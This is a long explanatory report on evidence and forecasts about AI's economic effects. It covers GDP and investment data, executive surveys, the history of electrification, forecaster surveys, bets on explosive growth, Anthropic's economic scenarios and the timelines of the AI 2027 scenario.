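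Other estimates vary widely. Capital Economics, a research firm quoted in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, calculates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025. The White House put the effect at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of that year. Estimates for short periods can be misleading because imports arrive unevenly. Soto and colleagues found that in some quarters imports cancelled much of the contribution from investment.

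Investment so far does not fit an industrial explosion well. Furman reports that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, cost-adjusted construction fell by 22% for factories and 13% for warehouses. Only power projects, a category that includes oil and gas, clearly grew, by 6%. Part of the fall in factory construction is probably unrelated to AI, since government subsidies had lifted it to record levels a few years before. The AI boom may also be displacing some other investment. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand raises interest rates and makes other building more expensive.

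American statistics could miss an industrial response in the countries that make the equipment, but the worldwide number of robots, which the industrial models depend on, is also growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, double the number six years earlier. Most are fixed machines that repeat a few movements, unlike the versatile robots in the models. Humanoid robots come closer, but factories still make very few of them. Binder's estimate of a doubling in roughly a year applies only once robots can do all the work.

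### Chips and revenue

*Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a paper co-written by Anton Korinek, estimates that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The computing power available to AI grew even faster than spending, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. It more than tripled each year, doubling about every seven months. These figures come from a summary of the paper in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark.

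AI companies' sales have grown at a similar rate. The White House reports that revenue at the top companies has been tripling each year, and Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Fast growth from a small base has little effect on GDP at first. If AI revenue starts at 0.2% of GDP and triples every year, it reaches 0.6% after one year, 1.8% after two and 5.4% after three. The gain in the third year is 3.6% of GDP, more than the whole economy usually grows in a year. Revenue overstates the contribution to output, since AI companies buy chips and electricity from others and some customers pay for AI instead of older software. But revenue can't triple for many more years without a visible change in GDP or a large loss of sales elsewhere.

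These figures match the software-first model, which predicts fast growth in AI and little change in the rest of the economy. They are not evidence that software alone can produce this growth, because the stock of chips was also growing fast. Slow diffusion of AI would produce much the same figures outside the AI industry, so GDP data cannot yet distinguish it from the software-first model.

### What executives report

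Evidence from inside firms also points to small effects. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% said their firms used AI, but 89% reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

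The survey has unusual strengths. In the United States and Britain, callers confirmed the executives' positions before they joined, and nobody paid them to take part. Central banks ran most of the panels, which helped attract people who know their firms' accounts. The main weakness is that the survey measures productivity as sales per employee, which so many other things affect that executives may not notice a 1% gain. The survey also predates the most capable models of 2026.

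The executives' own limited use of AI may explain why the effects were small. More than two thirds used AI at work, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what a person achieved in those hours, they would get less than 4% more done in a 40-hour week. Firms may also count very light use as "using AI". In the US Census Bureau's survey, which asks a different question, only 18% of businesses reported using AI in December 2025.

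Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment at their firms by 0.7%. The Americans among them expect a productivity gain of 2.25%, which is still only about 0.7% a year. British firms have since become fairly optimistic, and told the Bank of England in late 2026 that they expected a gain of about 0.9 percentage points a year. Executives may be too cautious about a technology that changes this fast, but they do expect a clear increase from the present rate.

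### What GDP can miss

One reason GDP can understate a new technology's benefits is that firms buy most AI as an input, as a baker buys flour. When a law firm pays for AI that drafts contracts, GDP rises only if the firm produces more or better legal services, or if the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

Falling prices make the result harder to measure. A translator who uses AI might translate twice as many pages at half the price and earn the same amount. Output has doubled, but statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so they will record the doubling only if their price index reflects the lower price. Soto and colleagues add that firms spend heavily on things that the accounts record badly, such as new procedures and training. While employees are reorganising a firm around AI, their time counts as a cost, but most of what they create does not count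 as investment, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.

The paper summarised in Import AI applies the same reasoning to AI itself. If a more capable answer counts as more output, American AI output rose by 2,271% in 2025, or almost 24-fold. Spending on computing, which is mostly what conventional statistics measure, rose only about 2.4-fold, so the cost of a given amount of AI must have fallen by about 90%.

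A reader of the newsletter objected that GDP already counts everything people buy, and asked what value was missing. The objection has some merit, because often nobody would have paid last year's price for an answer that now costs a tenth as much. The 24-fold rise is therefore a much better measure of capacity than of benefit. Capacity still matters for forecasting, because it shows how much work AI could take over if firms learned to use it. Korinek has since joined Anthropic, but he did most of the research before that.

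Software could improve enormously before the gains appeared in GDP. Industrial growth is easier to detect because statisticians can count tonnes of steel and units of electricity without knowing what they are worth. Muted economic data are therefore good evidence that no industrial explosion has begun, but much weaker evidence that no software explosion has.

### How long electrification took

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew unusually fast in the 1920s, about forty years after the power station opened.

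The economic historian Paul David traced much of the delay to the design of existing factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel, but the larger gain came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. Owners had little reason to do that until their old buildings and equipment wore out.

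By one measure, AI has spread much faster than electricity did. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms used AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Most adopt it through subscriptions, with little extra equipment per worker, so they have less to replace than factories did when they electrified. A firm can buy a subscription in an afternoon, but so far many have added AI to jobs that they otherwise leave as they were, much as early factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the same layout. Reorganising the work could still take years, though probably not decades if it requires no new buildings. Electrification is a closer guide to the industrial stage, when firms would have to build new factories and fill them with robots.

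### A modest effect or an early stage

Small effects today are compatible with very different futures. The table shows two cases, both starting with AI adding 0.15 percentage points to annual growth, the middle of the Bank of England's range. In one case that contribution stays the same, and in the other it doubles every year.

| Year | Steady contribution | Doubling contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
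| 2 | 0.15 points | 0.3 points |
| 3 | 0.15 points | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 0.15 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 0.15 points | 2.4 points |
| 6 | 0.15 points | 4.8 points |

In the second year the two cases differ by only 0.15 percentage points, which is too little to detect. For comparison, the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised the growth rate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3% in a single month, which changed growth for the year by about 0.2 percentage points. By the fifth year the difference between the two cases is obvious.

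The doubling is an assumption, and the data give no particular reason to expect it. They do rule out a large effect that has already happened. A 2023 prediction that AI would raise American growth to 10% by now was wrong, but the data so far are only weak evidence against the same prediction for 2032. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity starts to grow faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, which could reveal a change before total GDP does.

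### Limits on the building boom

AI companies' demand is already running into physical limits. Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's ordinary computer memory and most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Soto and colleagues describe this fast memory as a limit that tightens as models grow. Manufacturers have also been short of capacity for the specialised packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. Carollo and colleagues report that prices for such inputs have risen enough to increase overall inflation.

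The shortages have reached consumers. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, an Associated Press article published by WOKV, reports that demand from AI companies has sharply increased pressure on supplies of chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. It also reports that smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record. When a surge in demand raises prices more than production, factories cannot yet keep up, which is the kind of delay the industry-first model predicts.

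Electricity could become a tighter limit, and new sites can already wait years for a grid connection. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice as much as now. If computing capacity kept tripling every year from 2025 to 2030, it would grow 243-fold. Chips become more energy-efficient every year, but they will not become a hundred times more efficient in five years. So either data centres will use far more power than the agency expects, or computing capacity will grow much more slowly.

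Many communities don't want data centres. In September 2025, Google withdrew a plan for a large one in Indianapolis after residents objected. In a World Economic Forum survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026), 79% of chief economists expected significant local resistance to further building, and 78% were concerned about higher electricity prices for other customers. CBS News reports that economists and investors expect the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 elections to make data centres slower and more expensive to build, but not to stop construction. Some politicians want a moratorium, while others would accept construction under stricter conditions.

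Funding may limit construction before permits do. To justify the present level of investment, AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which Capital Economics considers very unlikely. It expects construction to slow, and calculates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1% off GDP growth. The larger risk to the economy is a fall in share prices, which would make wealthier households spend less. Slower construction would matter much more for AI development than for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity or capital could limit the growth of computing power. Developers would then have to rely on better software for most of their progress.

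## Forecasts, surveys and bets

Current statistics fit both a modest effect and the start of a large one, so expectations for the 2030s depend heavily on judgement. Researchers have surveyed economists, AI specialists and people with a record of accurate predictions, and a few people on each side have bet money on growth.

### What five groups expect

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago ran the most detailed survey between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and participants could revise answers that contradicted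 each other.

Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. For a capability to count, AI has to be as cheap and reliable as a person, but firms need not have adopted it.

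On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Everyone then forecast US economic growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table shows the median answers, with AI company employees and policy researchers combined as "AI experts".

| Group | Growth per year, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress | Growth per year, 2045–49 | With rapid AI progress |
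|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The 2.5% is slightly above most official and bank forecasts, which are around 2%. No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth, even if AI advances rapidly. The AI experts' forecasts are the highest, and in that scenario the median expert gives a 10% chance that growth would exceed 9.3% in the late 2040s. Economists expect a larger change in work. If AI advances rapidly, they think the share of adults who have or want a job would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall.

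Economists most often explained their growth forecasts by slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. That is a good reason to expect little by 2029, before the rapid scenario has fully arrived, but a weaker one to expect only 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, when firms would have had 15 years or more to adopt the machines. At 3.5%, the economy doubles every 20 years. In Binder's model, electricity output doubles within about four years of full automation. The gap is large, even though the rapid scenario stops short of full automation. Some participants may not have taken the scenario literally. Those who departed from it mostly assumed slower progress in robotics.

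The survey also has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. The screen prominently showed past growth rates, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates. The survey ended before most of the AI progress of 2026. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely but gave much the same economic forecasts.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

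In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues found the opposite when they divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. About 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely each level is.

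The 0.3% is too low because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed widely about which of those two is more likely, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about the economy.

A rough calculation from the survey's figures avoids the problem. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.0% with slow AI, 2.6% with moderate AI and 3.3% with rapid AI, but differ about AI's prospects as much as the lower and upper quartiles of the sample. One would expect 2.3% growth overall and the other 2.6%. Two economists who agree about AI's prospects but are at the lower and upper quartiles on growth in every scenario would expect 2.0% and 2.9%. Economics is still the larger source of disagreement, but by a much smaller margin than 16 to 0.3.

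AI's prospects matter so little here because these economists think even rapid AI would add only about a percentage point to growth. For someone who expects rapid AI to bring 30% growth, raising the probability of rapid AI from 7% to 20% adds more than 3 points to expected growth. Cunningham could therefore be right about the most optimistic people in the industry, who are probably rare in the survey because its organisers picked industry participants at random from research and engineering staff at AI companies. *AI's phony war?*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, concludes that technologists and economists mostly stop disagreeing when both have to forecast. That may be true of ordinary staff, but the best-known forecasts of explosive growth come from a few prominent people.

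*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces the divide largely to economics, because economists take weak links much more seriously than AI optimists do.

### Forecasts of faster AI research

A smaller survey found a similar pattern. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

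The groups nearly agreed once they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, with the experts giving 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. They still disagreed about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought such an acceleration implied human-level AI, which would change energy use massively. Superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent that.

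The exact percentages mean little because there were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. The deadline is now close, since the last two-year period that would count begins in January 2027. METR later found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which makes 8% look low. But that finding covers only one company and uses a different measure and a later starting point.

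In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a much higher probability for a related event. In *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), he estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

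Clark relied on public test results. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On a test of reproducing published research, it rose from about 21% to 95% in 15 months. When training small models to perform better, the best AI systems achieved about half of what human researchers had. Clark argued that this kind of engineering matters more than brilliance, because most AI progress comes from enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it. He doubted that AI could yet invent radically new ideas and noted that its new results in mathematics were still modest. AI has since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which makes that doubt less convincing.

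Clark's 60% is compatible with the experts' 20%, because an AI that trains its successor without human help has achieved recursive self-improvement but might work no faster than people who use AI. Clark expects uncreative systems to advance more slowly, and he expects weak links where fast digital work meets the physical world, as in drug trials.

### From 0.07 to 100% a year

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) compiles forecasts by economists and AI insiders. The table combines some of these forecasts with statements that Moll and Imas collected.

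| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | 2024 | AI adds 0.07 points a year |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | AI adds 0.15 points a year |
| OECD, for the most exposed rich countries | 2025 | AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | AI adds 1.5 points a year |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2026 | Growth of 10 to 15% a year |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | 2025 | Growth of 30% a year by 2035 |
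| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | 2024 | Growth of 30% a year or more |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | 2026 | "Economic doublings" in the 2030s |

The numbers are not strictly comparable. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, while Amodei's is for GDP. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, said that he did not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. Moll and Imas read Douglas's remark as growth of 100% a year, but in the words they quote he doesn't say how long a doubling would take, and at 15% annual growth it would take about five years.

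The low forecasts agree partly because they share a method. Acemoglu assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks, that firms will find it profitable in 23% of those within ten years, and that it saves 27% of the labour cost of each. AI then affects 4.6% of all tasks and saves about 1.2% of labour costs. Labour is only part of total costs, so productivity rises by about 0.7% over ten years. Economists at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank adapted the same method for Europe.

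This method barely allows for large improvements in AI. Even if AI helped with every task and every firm adopted it, the same savings per task would raise productivity by only about 15%, or 1.4% a year for a decade. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore reasonable for tools like those of 2023, but it is almost no guide to the effects of machines that replace workers entirely.

The split also doesn't follow professions neatly. Korinek is an economist, and his simulation with Suh reaches 18% growth. In *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI’s impact must be studied*, Hemmadi (2026) reports that more than 200 researchers and executives signed a statement in July saying that AI could transform the economy significantly and rapidly.

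### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, Moll found people willing to bet against his view. William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho put up $100,000 against each of them. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in any one-year period up to the end of 2033.

The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* measures growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell by 10% and then grew by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above its old peak. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Moll's side pays as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, and the stakes rise with inflation.

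At odds of four to one, the challengers break even if the probability of such growth is 20%, but that is only a rough guide to what they believe. Albanie and Cohen would win only if the world had become much richer, when an extra $100,000 might matter less to them, so they may have wanted a probability well above 20% before accepting. If MacAskill won, Moll would pay the $40,000 to a charity in a field such as AI safety rather than to him. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

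A win for the challengers would be strong evidence against models in which weak links slow growth for decades. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for example, AI raises output by only 4% by 2040. We could conclude far less from a win for Moll, who would still win if growth reached 14% a year, which is within Amodei's range. A software explosion could happen with little effect on GDP by 2033. The industrial models predict fast growth only after robots can do most of the work, and even then Binder's figures give about 13 to 17% a year if people reinvest only a fifth of output. Moll's win would count against GATE only if AI had automated a large share of tasks by 2033. An industrial explosion could also begin in another country.

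Two longer bets suit the industrial model better. *Explosive Growth Bet*, published on Bet On It, describes one between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output or world energy use rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Including energy use avoids most of the problems of measuring GDP when prices collapse. The economist Bryan Caplan has a similar bet with Holden Karnofsky that runs to the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did.

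### Why the two sides stay apart

Years of argument have barely moved either side. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026), by the economist Matt Clancy, describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts read each other's arguments and estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The experts' median stayed at 25%, while the superforecasters' fell from 5% to 2.5%. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise each other's case, but their forecasts still didn't converge.

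Clancy argues that the disagreement lasts because the arguments are weak evidence, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. Suppose one person gives explosive growth a 50% chance and another gives it 5%. Both then learn something that is twice as likely to be true if explosive growth is coming. The first should move to 67% and the second only to about 10%. Evidence a hundred times as likely would move them to 99% and 84%. Growth models and historical comparisons are the weak kind of evidence. This doesn't explain why the two groups started so far apart.

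Moll and Imas think technologists mainly extrapolate from their surroundings. A programmer who has watched AI take over most coding may expect the same in hospitals and on building sites. Clark's evidence is open to this objection because nearly all of it concerns software and mathematics. The best reply is that software is a special case, because AI that can do research could help automate other industries. Investors also have most to gain from automating whatever work is still expensive.

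Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. Executives raising money for data centres benefit when people expect enormous growth, but a financial interest doesn't reliably produce extreme forecasts. About half of the AI experts in the Chicago survey worked for AI companies, and the group's median forecast for the next few years was 2.5%, the same as the economists'.

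Economists may rely too much on past technologies. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked on GATE, assumed that AI could do most or all human tasks and asked whether economic growth would be at least ten times as fast for a decade. Clancy put the probability at 10 to 20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%. Because both assumed AI this capable, they were disagreeing about its effect on the economy.

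Clancy's best argument is that electricity, modern chemistry and computers all transformed daily life while American growth stayed at about 2% a year. He explains this with a simple model of research in which machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, freeing workers to help with the rest. But each remaining task also needs 1% more work each year, because new ideas become harder to find. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays steady. It accelerates only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task. Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, similarly notes that the spread of broadband added only about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s.

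Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each did a small part of the work and firms had to reorganise around them, whereas general AI could take over many tasks at once. He also points out that computing power, unlike the human workforce, grows with spending, and that growth sped up after the farming and industrial revolutions. Clancy answers that firms have always had good reasons to automate expensive work, but growth didn't accelerate. Besiroglu's reply is stronger if AI can do nearly everything, while Clancy's fits better if AI enters one occupation at a time, as it largely has so far.

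### How each group has done

People close to AI have repeatedly overestimated how soon it would replace workers. In *Arguing with a Techno-Optimist*, Gilman recalls that Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 against training more radiologists. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, made the same mistake when he expected truck drivers to become obsolete soon. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano says that many people expected AI to decimate translators' jobs, but the amount of translation work hadn't fallen. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* says that almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk predicted fully self-driving cars within about a year.

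Insiders have done better at predicting what AI can do, though their record is mixed. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Clark says most experts in 2017 wrongly expected general AI to come from agents that learned everything from scratch, instead of from models trained on huge amounts of existing text. After publishing *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, its forecasters moved their median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the change mainly to improvements in their model. More recently, however, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes several models in a row that exceeded a close observer's expectations. Caplan, who doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon, concedes that he will probably lose an earlier AI bet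 to Barnett.

Superforecasters have an excellent record on short-term political and economic questions. There is little evidence that their accuracy extends to AI or to distant events, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a discussion of the 2022 XPT forecasting tournament.

Economists' forecasts have been closer to actual growth so far. GATE's default settings gave 23% growth for 2027, while American output is growing at an ordinary pace. But the lowest economic forecasts may already be too low. British firms reported a 0.5% productivity gain over three years, which is most of the 0.7% that Acemoglu expected for the United States over ten. The two figures use different measures of productivity, so the comparison is only suggestive.

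## Scenarios: when the effects would come and what they would look like

A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, while a scenario works out what would follow from certain assumptions. A scenario can therefore be useful even if nobody expects it to come true. CFG's *The future of AI* sketches five futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and governments can check whether a policy would work in all of them.

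In an interview with Patel, Alex Imas, now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, recommended starting from an outcome, such as workers' share of income falling to zero, and asking what could have caused it. He thinks economists have a terrible record of forecasting. The classical economist David Ricardo correctly expected machines to take over the jobs of his time, but the mass unemployment he predicted didn't happen. He didn't foresee that cheaper goods would leave people with more money to spend on services, and that this spending would create new jobs.

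Detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to be right. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only an 11% chance of happening.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios for the American economy up to the start of 2030. It assigns them no probabilities. In the model, AI does none of the work of builders, cleaners or electricians, and affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning the management, professional, sales and office jobs that employ 62% of workers.

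AI's direct effect on productivity is roughly the product of four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of tasks that AI can affect, how often people actually use it for those tasks, and the gain each time. In the substantial scenario this gives:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%

(The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which represents a 57% gain in productivity.) GDP rises by more than 3%, because AI makes capital more profitable and investors supply more of it.

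| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
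| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share (60% before AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The scenarios also differ in how much AI replaces workers instead of helping them. Half of AI use replaces workers in the modest scenario and 90% does in the extreme one, where AI also creates no new tasks for people. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

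In the extreme scenario, MacAskill would win his bet against Moll. But workers as a group would gain almost nothing, because their share of GDP would fall from 60% to 45% while the economy grew by a third. Cognitive workers' total pay would fall by 31%, and total pay in other occupations would rise by nearly the same dollar amount, so almost all of the net gain would go to the owners of capital. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

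Cognitive workers could lose mainly jobs or mainly pay, depending on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, their pay would end up 42% lower than it would have been without AI, and only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would end up 3% higher than without AI, but 24% of them would be unemployed.

### The capital behind the scenarios

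The results also depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the yearly cost of using capital rises by 1%, investors supply 3% more of it. If they supplied only 1% more, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher instead of 32%. The average wage would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher, because machines would be scarce, so their owners would earn more and less would be left for workers. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, GDP would be 43% higher and the average wage 30% higher.

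Under this assumption, the extreme scenario needs about $66 trillion of additional buildings, machines and chips by 2030, because the model's capital stock is worth about three and a half years of GDP and ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Even the substantial scenario needs about $16 trillion. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together may invest about $1.1 trillion in 2027.

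Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that past saving rates would not supply so much capital in five years. They chose a high figure because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can build in a year or two with money from investors around the world. That is a reasonable argument for some extra capital, but $66 trillion is hard to reconcile with the accounts of an industrial explosion. In Binder's model, electricity output takes about four years to double even when robots do all the work, and the Anthropic scenarios contain no robots at all. The extreme scenario is therefore more plausible in its description of who gains and loses than in its timing of 15% growth.

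Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports other objections from economists who read a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model also leaves out falling demand, so it doesn't capture further job losses caused by people spending less when they lose wages.

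### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to reach that level on six of the eight by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

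When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. Fewer than a third of respondents answered all the questions needed for the calculation.

The 8.6% implies average growth of about 3.7% a year from 2025 to 2029, but it is not the public's own growth forecast. The median member of the public in the Chicago survey forecast 2.4%. The two surveys asked different people at different times, but the gap suggests that people can expect AI to do a great deal without concluding that the economy will grow much faster.

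### Why automated research adds so little

In the extreme scenario, faster research makes the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. With Davidson, Korinek also co-wrote the network model, in which a singularity can follow within six years. The two results are compatible because the models include different feedback loops.

In the Anthropic model, research receives a set share of GDP, so a third more GDP means a third more research. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% to about 2% a year, a small increase that takes decades to add up. New ideas also don't improve AI in the model. Korinek and colleagues fix AI's progress in advance in each scenario, so the assumed productivity gains already include any benefit from AI improving itself. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement. One can therefore assume a software explosion in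 this model, but the model can't produce one or show how likely it is.

The network model includes the missing feedback loops between software, chips and output, and it runs past 2030. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics. They think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a software-first scenario almost month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, stays a few months ahead of a Chinese rival. By September 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that surpasses human AI researchers. Soon 300,000 copies are working at 60 times human speed and making years of progress in weeks.

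The economy changes much less at first. In *AI 2027*, AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by October 2027, but it has also created some new ones. Unemployment has risen by only about a percentage point, and economists still disagree about AI's effects. In the summary given by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029.

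That last step is the hardest to believe. Denain and Rivière's most optimistic plausible figure for late 2030 is ten million new humanoid robots a year, which would leave most physical work to people. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of chips, from obstacles to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. A software explosion requires only the obstacles to AI progress to be weak, while an automated economy by 2029 requires both kinds to be weak.

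Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved its dates later. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

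Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly in August. They estimated that events were running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They also added to their model the training that AI needs before it can benefit from better software, which lowered the modelled probability of a very fast takeoff.

METR's report on Anthropic then led to a much larger change in the forecasts. In November the forecasters judged that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, where Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance that AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people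 are overreacting.

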